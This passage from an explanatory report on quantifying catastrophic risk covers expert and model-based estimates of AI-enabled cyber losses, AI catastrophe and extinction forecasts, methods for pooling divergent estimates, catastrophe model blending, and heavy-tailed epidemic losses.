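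Multiplying all the low values gives about $29,000 a year, and multiplying all the high ones gives about $16 billion. Both results are very unlikely because every factor would have to be extreme at once. To measure how unlikely, the team fits a curve to each factor's range, then repeatedly draws a value from each curve and multiplies the values. The average result is higher than $102 million because most of the ranges for quantities extend further above the most likely value than below it. The team calculates a quantity's average as (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* and *b* are the ends of its range and *m* is its most likely value. If the table's low and high values are the ends, the average number of gangs is 13.5 rather than 10, and the expected loss is well above $150 million.

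The researchers check the ransom part of the estimate against outside data. The model implies about $20 million a year in ransoms for the ten gangs. If all of the roughly 3,000 people working as affiliates earned at the same rate, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million, close to the $813 million that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis reports for 2024. This check is useful but covers only a fifth of the damage. The rest is the cost of recovery, which is estimated from a security vendor's survey with the same weaknesses as the cyber surveys in the previous section.

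The scenario is also narrow. It implies about 130 successful attacks a year, while criminals carried out around 2,500 ransomware attacks in the first three months of 2025. Adding up the nine scenarios would not give the total cost of cybercrime or AI's share of it.

### What AI adds to the estimate

To estimate the effect of AI, the team linked each factor to an AI model's ability on two public sets of hacking tasks: Cybench, with 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. They asked experts to estimate each factor if the gang could use an AI model that solves every task up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

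The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each scenario required 50 estimates per expert, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty, so the team used human experts only for the ransomware attack on smaller firms. For the other eight scenarios, it asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security professionals.

In the scenario that both the human experts and the language model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Because these factors are multiplied together, the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times the model's in some cases. Nobody knows which estimates are closer to the truth, but eight of the nine scenarios use the model's more conservative estimates, which affects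 comparisons with the ninth.

With AI systems as capable as the best of October 2025, the expected loss rises in seven of the nine scenarios. It falls in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The language model's output sometimes included the argument that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. Replacing a range of 1 to 40 gangs with a range of 5 to 15 lowers the average from 13.5 to 10, even if the best guess stays at 10. So part of the apparent drop in risk comes from cutting off the upper end of the range.

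The team also modelled an AI system that can solve every task in both sets, and the expected loss rose again. AI models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so this version is probably the better guide to current risk. Both versions assume that defenders don't improve their systems and that attackers can get around an AI company's safeguards, which pushes the estimates up. The method is also of little use for estimating losses from entirely new attacks, because multiplying a baseline of zero by any increase still gives zero.

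Its treatment of rare disasters, by contrast, probably makes the estimate too low. The experts state how unsure they are about the average damage per attack, but the method doesn't model how much damage varies between attacks. Suppose one successful attack in 10,000 spread out of control and cost $10 billion. That would add $1 million to the average damage per attack and more than double the expected loss. At 130 successful attacks a year, such an attack would happen about once in 77 years, so no expert would have seen one. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably underestimates total risk when losses have a heavy tail, and they recommend modelling the tail separately.

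In one test, Murray and colleagues changed three of a model's 12 baseline probabilities before sending it to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This suggests reviewers notice wrong inputs, though it doesn't show that the inputs they accept are right. A stronger test would compare the predictions with later losses. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely change, something in the model is wrong. For now, the team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures.

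### A panel of 272 experts

SaferAI's method breaks a risk into parts, whereas *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, asked about whole outcomes. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each of 24 risks they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or rights.

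| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, current practices | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The panel's average estimates put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks under current practices, and above 5% for all 24 even with safeguards.

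If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The researchers warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated and the panel never estimated them jointly. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under either of the first two rows. If the panel's numbers don't imply a very high chance of some catastrophe, many of them must cover the same few events, and a funder who added up the rows would count those events several times.

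The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. When the researchers tested the survey on six experts, they found that this was too low, because some estimates already put current yearly damage above it. They cite GovAI's estimate of the cost of cybercrime, and note that work on global catastrophes usually starts at $100 billion or more. They raised the threshold to $100 billion so that it would separate a catastrophe from an ordinary year.

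The new threshold doesn't fully solve the problem. GovAI's estimate of $500 billion a year, five times the new threshold, covers all cybercrime, with or without AI, but the panel needed to estimate only the part that AI causes. If experts counted losses over the whole five years, AI would need to cause only 4% of cybercrime losses at their current level to reach $100 billion. An expert who thought of a single disaster would give a much lower probability than one who thought of accumulated fraud, even if they agreed about everything else. Raising the threshold also left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion unclassified, because the level below catastrophic ends at $10 billion.

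The width of the top level, which runs from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion, matters even more for estimating expected loss. With a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities over five years, the expected loss would be $4.3 billion a year if every such catastrophe cost $100 billion, and $430 billion a year if every one cost $10 trillion. The panel's answers are consistent with both figures, so the estimate has a hundredfold range even if the probability is right. The top level's thresholds for deaths and financial loss also don't match. At the $1.3 million per death that Glennerster and colleagues use for pandemics, a million deaths would be a loss of $1.3 trillion, 13 times the financial threshold.

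The probabilities may be too high. The researchers say that people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that each expert rated only the risks in their own field. The panel was also chosen for its knowledge of AI rather than its forecasting record. However, the researchers found that its estimates were within about a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. That is reasonable agreement for questions like these, but still a large gap when setting a budget.

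Experts estimated that safeguards reduce the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points. Funders need estimates like this, but this one doesn't include what the safeguards would cost. The researchers described them only as pragmatic and cost-effective, because they feared that a specific budget would anchor the answers. The experts may therefore have imagined very different policies.

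### Writing the disaster before pricing it

Both approaches ask experts about risks that someone has already put on a list. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that for advanced AI the list itself is the main problem, because some of the worst outcomes may be ones nobody has thought of. They also point to the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past ones.

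Under one proposal, one group would write detailed accounts of possible disasters, including how each starts, spreads and might be stopped. Insurance underwriters, who estimate risks to price policies, would then estimate the probability of each scenario and the loss it would cause. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the cycle would repeat with new scenarios. There is a precedent in the American terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from imagined attacks.

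Their mathematical version starts from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss up to time *t* is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the loss from one event. The expected annual loss is the average number of events per year times the average loss per event. Carpenter and colleagues divide events into those already observed, those imagined but not observed, and those not yet imagined. An analyst who relies on history counts only the observed events. Each round of scenario writing moves some events from the third group to the second, where an underwriter can price them.

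Suppose incident records contain one AI-related fraud a year, with an average loss of $50 million. A scenario writer then describes a faulty update to an AI system that many hospitals share, and an underwriter estimates that it has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year and would cause a $20 billion loss. Including this scenario adds $100 million to the expected annual loss, raising it from $50 million to $150 million.

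Carpenter and colleagues show that under certain assumptions this process produces better estimates than historical data alone. The result depends on underwriters being able to judge events for which they have no claims data. The loss is easier to estimate than the probability, because a detailed scenario specifies which buildings, workers and customers are affected. But each added detail makes that exact scenario less likely, so the underwriter has to decide which similar disasters to include in the probability. One underwriter might price only a faulty update to a hospital system and another might price any failure of shared medical software, and their probabilities could differ by a factor of 100.

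A vivid story could also make a disaster seem more likely than it is. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers independent of the underwriters, which should help, since people tend to believe their own stories. They also argue that the process can reduce excessive pessimism. A vague fear is hard to argue with, but an underwriter can examine the steps in a written scenario and give it a low probability if they are implausible.

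The simplest version of the model assumes that losses follow an exponential distribution, in which the mean is only 1.4 times the median. In the cyber databases that CISA compared, the mean was 7 to 97 times the median. Carpenter and colleagues go on to a more general model, but using the simple one for AI losses would leave out most of the heavy tail.

### Forecasts of human extinction

The most extreme scenario is human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) spent months debating such risks. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much.

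The institute later brought together a small group of people worried about AI and a group of sceptics. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, a more than 150-fold difference. The estimates had moved only slightly closer together. If the groups had disagreed mainly because they knew different facts, discussion should have narrowed the gap more, so they probably disagreed about how to reason from the facts they shared.

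There is little evidence about which group to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years, not over 78 years. One tournament question was settled in July 2025, when AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster had given this outcome a chance of about 2%, and the median expert about 9%. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. That counts somewhat against the lower extinction estimates, though fast progress in mathematics doesn't show that AI will kill anyone.

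These forecasts look very different from the 272-expert panel's 21.5%, but they concern different outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that the tournament's estimates were between 0.01% and 0.35% for AI causing a catastrophe by 2030 that kills at least 800 million people. The panel's threshold was a million deaths, 800 times lower. If the probability of a disaster fell by a factor of slightly more than four each time the death toll rose tenfold, a 21.5% chance of at least a million deaths would match a chance of about 0.35% of at least 800 million. That is a tail exponent of about 0.6, close to the 0.71 that Marani and colleagues found for epidemics. So the panel may not disagree with the tournament's more pessimistic forecasters. The comparison is rough because the panel's catastrophes also include financial and political ones.

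An analyst can turn an extinction probability into an expected loss by first calculating expected deaths. The experts' 3% chance of losing 8.1 billion people gives 243 million expected deaths, or about 3.1 million a year if spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The superforecasters' 0.38% gives about 395,000 a year. The pandemic estimates range from about 240,000 to 2.5 million deaths a year, so the superforecasters' figure is within that range and the experts' is above it. At $1.3 million per death, the expected loss is about $510 billion a year using the superforecasters' forecast and $4 trillion using the experts'.

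Spreading the deaths evenly is a strong assumption, since the tournament's low estimates for 2030 suggest that forecasters placed most of the risk later in the century. The timing matters because, at a discount rate of 4% a year, a loss 60 years from now counts for about a tenth of the same loss today.

The price per death is even harder to defend here, because it reflects how people value small changes in their own risk of death. Applied to everyone, it gives a loss of about $10.5 quadrillion, or roughly a century of the world's output. Nobody could pay that sum, and it still leaves out everyone who would have been born later. An analyst who counts those people could multiply the loss by any defensible number, and the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters would then be a minor part of the disagreement.

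## Averaging estimates that are far apart

A government that has several estimates of a risk but must set a single budget for it will often average the estimates. The choice of average hardly matters when the estimates are close together, but when they differ by factors of ten, one kind of average can easily be twenty times as large as another. Forecasting researchers disagree about which to use.

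### Matching the estimates first

As with the two figures for Hurricane Andrew, an average means little unless the estimates cover the same things. For pandemics, averaging El Turabi and Saynisch's $60 billion a year with the $712 billion from Glennerster and colleagues gives $386 billion, but only the higher figure includes deaths. Averaging only their figures for lost output, $60 billion and $67 billion, gives about $64 billion. A funder who cares about deaths should instead add their cost to the $60 billion before averaging it with the $712 billion.

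Probabilities need the same treatment. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an entry in an essay contest held by the Future Fund, a charitable funder, compares two estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimate was about 5%, and the fund's was 15%. Carlsmith's runs to 2070 and allows for the possibility that nobody builds sufficiently advanced AI by then, while the fund's has no end date and assumes that somebody does. The fund's number would therefore be higher even if it and Carlsmith agreed about everything, and averaging the two gives 10%, which isn't an estimate of either probability.

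### Five estimates and two averages

Suppose five matched estimates of one risk remain, at $0.1 billion, $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion and $1,000 billion a year. Arithmetic pooling adds them and divides by five, which gives $222 billion. Geometric pooling averages their logarithms. With the estimates in billions, the base-10 logarithms are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their average is 1, so the geometric mean is $10 billion, the same as the median.

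The highest estimate supplies 90% of the arithmetic mean, and the three lowest supply 1% between them. Changing one estimate at a time shows how differently the averages respond:

| Change to the five estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | $222 billion | $10 billion |
| Highest rises to $2,000 billion | $422 billion | $11.5 billion |
| Highest dropped | $28 billion | $3.2 billion |
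| Lowest falls to $0.001 billion | $222 billion | $4 billion |

Anyone who uses the arithmetic mean should spend most of their time checking the highest estimate, because it largely determines the result when estimates are far apart. The geometric mean is much less sensitive to that estimate but can fall a long way if one analyst thinks the risk is negligible.

### How far the mean lies above the median

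Estimates that differ by factors often fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The median of a lognormal distribution is also its geometric mean. The arithmetic mean is higher:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. The mean exceeds the median because an error of a given ratio is larger in dollars above the median than below it. A value ten times the median is nine medians above it, while a value one tenth of the median is only 0.9 medians below it.

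In a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude (2.303 in natural logarithms), the mean is exp(2.303²/2), or about 14, times the median. If the standard deviation is two orders of magnitude, the exponent is four times as large and the mean is about 40,000 times the median.

| Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | Mean divided by median | Chance that the true value exceeds the mean |
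|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 28% |
| 1 | 14 | 12.5% |
| 1.5 | 390 | 4% |
| 2 | 40,000 | 1% |

When estimates are spread over two orders of magnitude, the true value is almost certainly below their mean, but the mean is still the correct figure for calculating an expected loss.

The formula is unreliable when there are few estimates. The five in the example have a standard deviation of 1.41 orders of magnitude, so the lognormal curve fitted to them has a mean of about $2 trillion, twice the highest estimate. Dividing by four instead of five when calculating the standard deviation, which is also common, gives 1.58 orders and a mean of $7.6 trillion. An analyst who fits a lognormal to so few estimates is relying mostly on the shape of the curve at values that nobody estimated.

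### The geometric mean of odds and the expected-value reply

Geometric pooling of probabilities usually takes the geometric mean of the odds, meaning the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, and 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999. The geometric mean of these odds is about 1 to 95, or a probability of 1.04%. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 5.05%.

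Sevilla (2021), in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, mainly because it beat the arithmetic mean and the median in two large comparisons of forecasting accuracy. It also gives the same answer whether experts pool their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. A third advantage is that it responds more to confident forecasts. If an outsider puts an event at 10% and an insider lowers their estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the arithmetic mean stays at about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

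Critics reply that choosing by expected value requires the arithmetic mean. Suppose a funder can take a certain gain of 10 or a gamble that pays 500 with a probability that one expert puts at 10% and another at 0.1%. The gamble is worth 50 if the optimist is right and 0.5 if the sceptic is right. A funder who thinks each is equally likely to be right should therefore take the gamble, valuing it at 25.25, which is 500 times the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities. A funder who used the geometric mean would value it at 5 and refuse. If the sceptic's estimate fell to one in a billion, the gamble would still be worth about 25, but its value under the geometric mean would be less than 0.01.

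This reply seems right whenever either expert could be correct. It works because expected value is proportional to probability, so averaging the probabilities gives the same answer as averaging the values. Other quantities, such as expected lifetime, aren't proportional to probability. If two experts put an institution's yearly chance of failing at 10% and 0.1%, they expect it to last 10 years and 1,000 years, an average of 505. Averaging the probabilities first gives 5.05%, which implies only about 20 years. An analyst should calculate the quantity that matters under each estimate and then average the results.

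Mennen (2021), in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, objects that taking the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts assigns 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Rescaling the three numbers to sum to 100% makes the answer for one event depend on whether anyone asked about the others.

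The problem can be much worse for losses. Suppose two experts agree that a risk costs $101 billion a year. One attributes $1 billion to lost output and $100 billion to deaths, and the other says the reverse. The geometric mean for each part is $10 billion, so the parts add up to $20 billion, about a fifth of the total that both experts accept. The arithmetic means add up to $101 billion.

A single outlier can still make the arithmetic mean misleading. A reader of Mennen's essay imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and one who puts it at 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make lottery tickets worth buying. Another reader replied with a case where the outlier is right. Nine people guess that a given genetic sequence is very unlikely to infect them, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every variant of the COVID-19 virus.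 The numbers are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the numbers can handle both correctly.

### Matching the pooling rule to the evidence

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows when each rule gives the correct probability. Arithmetic averaging is correct when the estimates describe alternative cases and only one applies. Multiplying the odds is correct when experts start from even odds and have independent evidence about the same case. The geometric mean of odds is correct when the experts have identical evidence, or when each expert's log-odds are twice as large as the evidence justifies.

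Many estimates of catastrophic loss seem to describe alternative outcomes. A solar storm either destroys hundreds of transformers or trips the grid for a few days, and averaging the two models reflects uncertainty about which will happen. Sevilla also makes an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, recommending the arithmetic mean. When a reader asked how to combine extinction estimates from different curves fitted to the same data, Sevilla again chose the mean, while the reader preferred the median. Sevilla's reason was that a high mean shows that the main uncertainty is whether the tail is fat.

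Sometimes experts have separate samples of the same process. Suppose two analysts begin with no view about the yearly chance of a disaster, and each studies a different century of records. One finds ten disasters and the other finds none. Using the usual formula, (disasters + 1)/(years + 2), they estimate next year's chance at 10.8% and 1.0%. Someone with both records would estimate 5.4%. The arithmetic mean of the two estimates, 5.9%, is closer to that figure than the geometric mean of odds, which gives 3.3%.

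Pettigrew and Weisberg prove a result in *Geometric Pooling* that explains why the arithmetic mean does well here. If two analysts have samples of the same size and share a starting distribution of a common type, geometrically pooling their distributions for the unknown rate gives the same probability for the next event as taking the arithmetic mean of their predictions. The pooled distribution is too wide, as if the analysts had only half their data, but its centre is about right. So a supporter of geometric pooling can accept the arithmetic mean for next year's probability, depending on what the experts report.

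The choice of average can change an estimate by more than a factor of ten. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* asked 42 people for the probability of each of six steps toward a catastrophe caused by AI that humans can't control. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%, and people who gave a direct estimate averaged 23.2%. But the essay's headline figure is 1.6%, which treats every step as uncertain and takes the geometric mean of the odds. If the method draws each step independently from the survey answers, the arithmetic mean of the results is still 18.7%, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means. In that case, the drop to 1.6% comes almost entirely from the choice of average.

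The essay's lower figure reflects the fact that most of the simulated cases have a low risk. But a funder deciding by expected value should use the higher figure, if the survey answers are reasonably accurate. Geometric pooling also can't use answers of 0% or 100%, which have no usable odds, so the essay changed them to 1% and 99%. As a result, a respondent who said 99.9% counted as more certain than one who said 100%.

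### What accuracy on ordinary questions can show

Forecasting data provide modest evidence for the geometric mean. Satopää and colleagues (2014) found it more accurate than the arithmetic mean on 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 forecasters. In an analysis of about 850 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.

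Other comparisons are less clear. When *ForecastBench* (2024) pooled forecasts from AI models, the geometric methods scored 0.194 and the median scored 0.197, a difference much smaller than the margin of error of about 0.024. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that averaging log-odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities.

Accuracy on ordinary forecasting questions provides little evidence about which pooling rule to use for rare events, partly because the rules give similar results on ordinary questions. For forecasts of 30% and 60%, the arithmetic mean is 45% and the geometric mean of odds gives 44.5%. For 10% and 0.1%, the two results differ by a factor of about five.

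The scores are also poorly suited to decisions about catastrophes. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) points out that the usual scores treat "true" and "false" alike, so they penalize a 1% forecast of an earthquake that happens as much as a 99% forecast of one that doesn't. A precaution that costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent is worth buying when the probability of that loss is above 0.1%. Tammet and colleagues show that the Brier score gives equal weight to every such threshold from 0% to 100%, so all the thresholds below 1% together get one hundredth of the weight. A pooling rule could do badly at all of those thresholds and still score well.

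A record made up only of rare events would be a better test, but it would have to be very long. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) shows that the useful sample size is the number of rare outcomes, not the number of forecasts. Comparing two sets of 99% ranges over 10,000 days depends on little more than a hundred days when an outcome fell outside a range. An analyst would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to reject a yearly chance of 1% with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 years to reject 0.1%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking in advance whether the expected data could distinguish two forecasts. Its tests for a true probability of 0.1% used 2,000 to 20,000 observations.

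Short records also tend to favour low estimates. Coelho finds that when a record contains few rare outcomes, a standard statistical test often favours the less cautious forecaster, whichever one is actually better. In 250-day windows for seven stock indices, 18.4% of the significant results favouring the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those favouring the more cautious model. Geometric pooling gives the lower estimate of a rare event, so a record with few or no such events would also make it look better than it is.

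Simulated worlds avoid some of these problems. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, ran a city-building game 1,000 times from each starting point to closely estimate the true probabilities, and asked 24 AI models for forecasts. Events with a true chance of 5% or less had an average chance of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts for them ranged from 5% to 30%. None of the models beat a constant forecast of 5%.

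This suggests that estimates of rare events may be too high, which would favour the geometric mean. But part of the effect comes from the researchers choosing events that turned out to be rare. A forecaster who couldn't tell these from common events would overestimate them even if well calibrated overall. The result also comes from AI models playing a game, and human experts may err differently. If every estimate on a panel is too high, no average will fix the error, because an average can't fall below the lowest estimate.

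### Averaging probabilities or averaging losses

Insurers face the same choice when they combine whole exceedance curves from two catastrophe models that disagree. *Catastrophe Model Blending* (Calder, Couper and Lo, 2013) describes two methods. A frequency blend averages the probabilities for a given loss. If one model gives a 1% yearly chance of losing at least 200 and another gives 2%, the blend gives 1.5%. A severity blend averages the losses at a given probability. If the 1-in-100-year loss is 200 in one model and 300 in the other, the blend gives 250.

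Mao (2015), in a seminar presentation that is also called *Catastrophe Model Blending*, gives a small example with seven events in each model. The events have the same probabilities in both models, but the losses are higher in model A. Combining them with equal weights gives these results:

| | Model A | Model B | Frequency blend | Severity blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | 238 | 160 | 199 | 199 |
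| Chance per year of losing at least 4,000 | 4% | 0% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Chance per year of losing at least 4,500 | 1% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Largest possible loss | 5,000 | 3,504 | 5,000 | 4,252 |

Expected loss is the area under the exceedance curve. Averaging two curves vertically, by probability, or horizontally, by loss, gives the same expected loss if both averages are arithmetic and use the same weights. This does not hold for geometric averages.

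Frequency and severity blends have different tails because a frequency blend keeps the possibility that either model is right, while a severity blend replaces both with a compromise. The difference grows as the estimates get further apart. Suppose two models agree that a disaster has a 1% yearly chance, but one puts the loss at $10 billion and the other at $1,000 billion. The frequency blend gives a 0.5% chance of each loss. The severity blend gives a 1% chance of a $505 billion loss, which neither model predicts. The expected loss is $5.05 billion a year either way, but a company that reserved $505 billion would be ruined if the disaster happened and the higher estimate were right.

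Calder and colleagues prefer frequency blending for adding up an insurer's exposure, partly because it preserves the models' disagreement in the final figures. They accept that there is also a case for severity blending, since a middle estimate limits the error whichever model is right. Neither method corrects a bad model, and both require models that cover the same hazards and regions.

### Weighting the experts

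Equal weights are a strong assumption in the five-estimate example because they give the $1,000 billion figure a 20% chance of being right. Lowering its weight to 5% and splitting the rest equally among the other four reduces the arithmetic mean from $222 billion to $76 billion. Lowering it to 1% reduces the mean to $37 billion.

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) summarizes Roger Cooke's method, the best-known way to set weights from evidence. Before giving their real estimates, experts give ranges for test quantities that the analyst knows and they don't. The analyst scores these ranges on calibration and information. Experts are well calibrated if their 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time, and informative if those ranges are narrow. The method rewards both because an expert who gives very wide ranges might be well calibrated but tell the analyst almost nothing.

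Weights can matter more than the pooling rule. In the Metaculus analysis, giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the geometric mean's score from 0.130 to 0.116, while switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean without weighting improved the score only from 0.138 to 0.130. Sevilla also recommends weighting by track record. The superforecasters showed that some people forecast better than others over hundreds of questions, but *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) finds in simulations that 100 questions are too few to reliably show differences in long-term accuracy.

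Catastrophes make the problem harder because experts have to be tested on questions about something else. An epidemiologist might predict next winter's flu deaths very well and still know little about the chance of a pandemic worse than 1918. Cooke's method can identify overconfident experts, but it can't confirm that someone's 1-in-500 estimates are right. Mao suggests that insurers weight models by comparing their assumptions with historical losses and current science, but adds that historical data can't calibrate the tail. A related correction, shrinkage, moves unreliable estimates toward a prior expectation.

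A pooled figure can be uninformative even when the weights are good. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* cites work by Weerahandi and Zidek showing that weighted averages are unsatisfactory when experts' estimates are widely separated, as early climate estimates were. *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for combining expert opinion in clinical trials, includes a measure of how much the experts' distributions overlap. When they barely overlap, it recommends considering whether to report the disagreement separately, since a pooled figure may hide it. That seems like good advice for budgets too, because an official learns more from "either $10 billion or $1,000 billion" than from "$505 billion".

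### Estimates that copy one source

A simple average counts each estimate as separate information. Suppose an agency finds four estimates of a risk, three at $10 billion and one at $1,000 billion. Their arithmetic mean is $258 billion. If the three low estimates all come from one old study, the agency has only two independent estimates, with a mean of $505 billion. If instead one report gave $10 billion and three repeated the same $1,000 billion figure, counting all four separately would raise the mean from $505 billion to $753 billion. People probably repeat alarmingly large numbers more often, so copying may raise averages more than it lowers them.

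Shared background knowledge causes a subtler kind of double counting. In an example from *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026), the odds of an event are 4 to 1 before anyone investigates. Two experts each find independent evidence that doubles the odds, so both report 8 to 1. Multiplying their reports gives 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. The starting odds should count only once, so the correct odds are 4 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1, a probability of 94.1%.

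Tammet and colleagues find that a single correction to the log-odds gives the right answer when the experts' evidence is fully independent or fully shared. No single correction works when each expert has one shared and one private piece of evidence, because the adjustment needed depends on what the shared piece showed. They recommend recording which evidence each estimate uses.

Published loss estimates rarely come with such records, so an analyst has to trace the references, group the estimates that depend on the same model or data, and weight each group as a single estimate. Grouped this way, the four estimates of lost output from pandemics count as three at most, since two of them draw on World Bank work.

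## When the average depends on the rarest events

The previous section combined estimates of expected loss, each of which is itself an average over possible outcomes. For some hazards, most of that average comes from disasters larger than any on record, so the estimate depends on how an analyst treats events that nobody has seen. In some models, the expected loss is infinite.

### The Pareto law and its mean

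Analysts often describe very uneven losses with the Pareto law. Above some minimum loss m, the probability that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

Here α is the tail exponent. At α = 2, losses above ten times a given size are 100 times rarer than losses above that size. At α = 1 they are 10 times rarer, and at α = 0.7 only 5 times rarer. If α is above 1, the mean loss is

mean = αm/(α − 1)

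The mean is twice the minimum loss at α = 2 and eleven times the minimum at α = 1.1. It is infinite when α is 1 or less.

Sorting losses into tenfold bands (m to 10m, 10m to 100m, and so on) shows why. At α = 2, each band adds a tenth as much to the mean as the band below it, so the sum soon levels off. At α = 1, losses in each band are ten times larger and ten times rarer than in the band below, so every band adds the same amount, about 2.3m, and the sum grows without limit. At α = 0.7, each band adds twice as much as the one below.

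When α is only slightly above 1, the mean exists but the average of past losses usually understates it. At α = 1.1, the worst 1% of events account for 66% of the mean. A record of 100 events has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and its average will then be around 3.8m instead of 11m. A few records contain an extremely large event, which makes their average far too high. These errors would balance out over many records, but only one record exists. Taleb (2020), a statistician at New York University, estimates that at α ≈ 1.13 it takes 10¹⁴ observations to get an average as reliable as one from 30 draws from a bell curve.

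When the tail exponent α of the loss distribution is 1 or below, the average of past losses does not converge to a finite value as more events are recorded. At α = 0.7, a record with ten times as many events typically has an average 2.7 times as high.

Many catastrophic losses seem to fall in this range. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects published tail exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and nuclear accidents, about 0.7 for some windstorm losses, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. Marani and colleagues' estimate of 0.71 for epidemics is similar. But these estimates come from the few largest events in each record, and the argument over pandemics shows how uncertain they can be.

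### The dispute over 72 epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The average death toll is 4.9 million and the median is 76,000. The Black Death alone accounts for about 39% of all the deaths. If the mean were finite, the largest event's share of the total would shrink toward zero as the record grew, but Cirillo and Taleb see no sign of that.

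Cirillo and Taleb fitted a Pareto-type curve to the 35% of epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people and estimated a tail exponent of about 0.62. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.7, which includes values above 1, where the mean is finite. They acknowledge in a footnote that more data could lead to a finite mean, but prefer to treat it as infinite.

An epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, so the true mean must be finite. To allow for this, Cirillo and Taleb transformed the death tolls with a logarithmic formula that sends the world's population, 7.7 billion, to infinity. The formula barely changes the tolls on record. For example, the Black Death's 137.5 million becomes 138.7 million. They fitted the curve to the transformed numbers and then converted the results back to deaths. The resulting mean is 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold,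 compared with 13.9 million in the record, and 7 million for all epidemics, compared with 4.9 million.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same data and found that they don't establish a Pareto tail. One problem is that the list is missing epidemics, with only the Black Death recorded between 735 and 1485. Cirillo and Taleb had tested whether gaps mattered by randomly dropping up to seven epidemics, but this can't correct for epidemics that nobody recorded. The problem matters less than it might, because Corral got similar results from the 50 epidemics between 1485 and 2000, where the record is more even.

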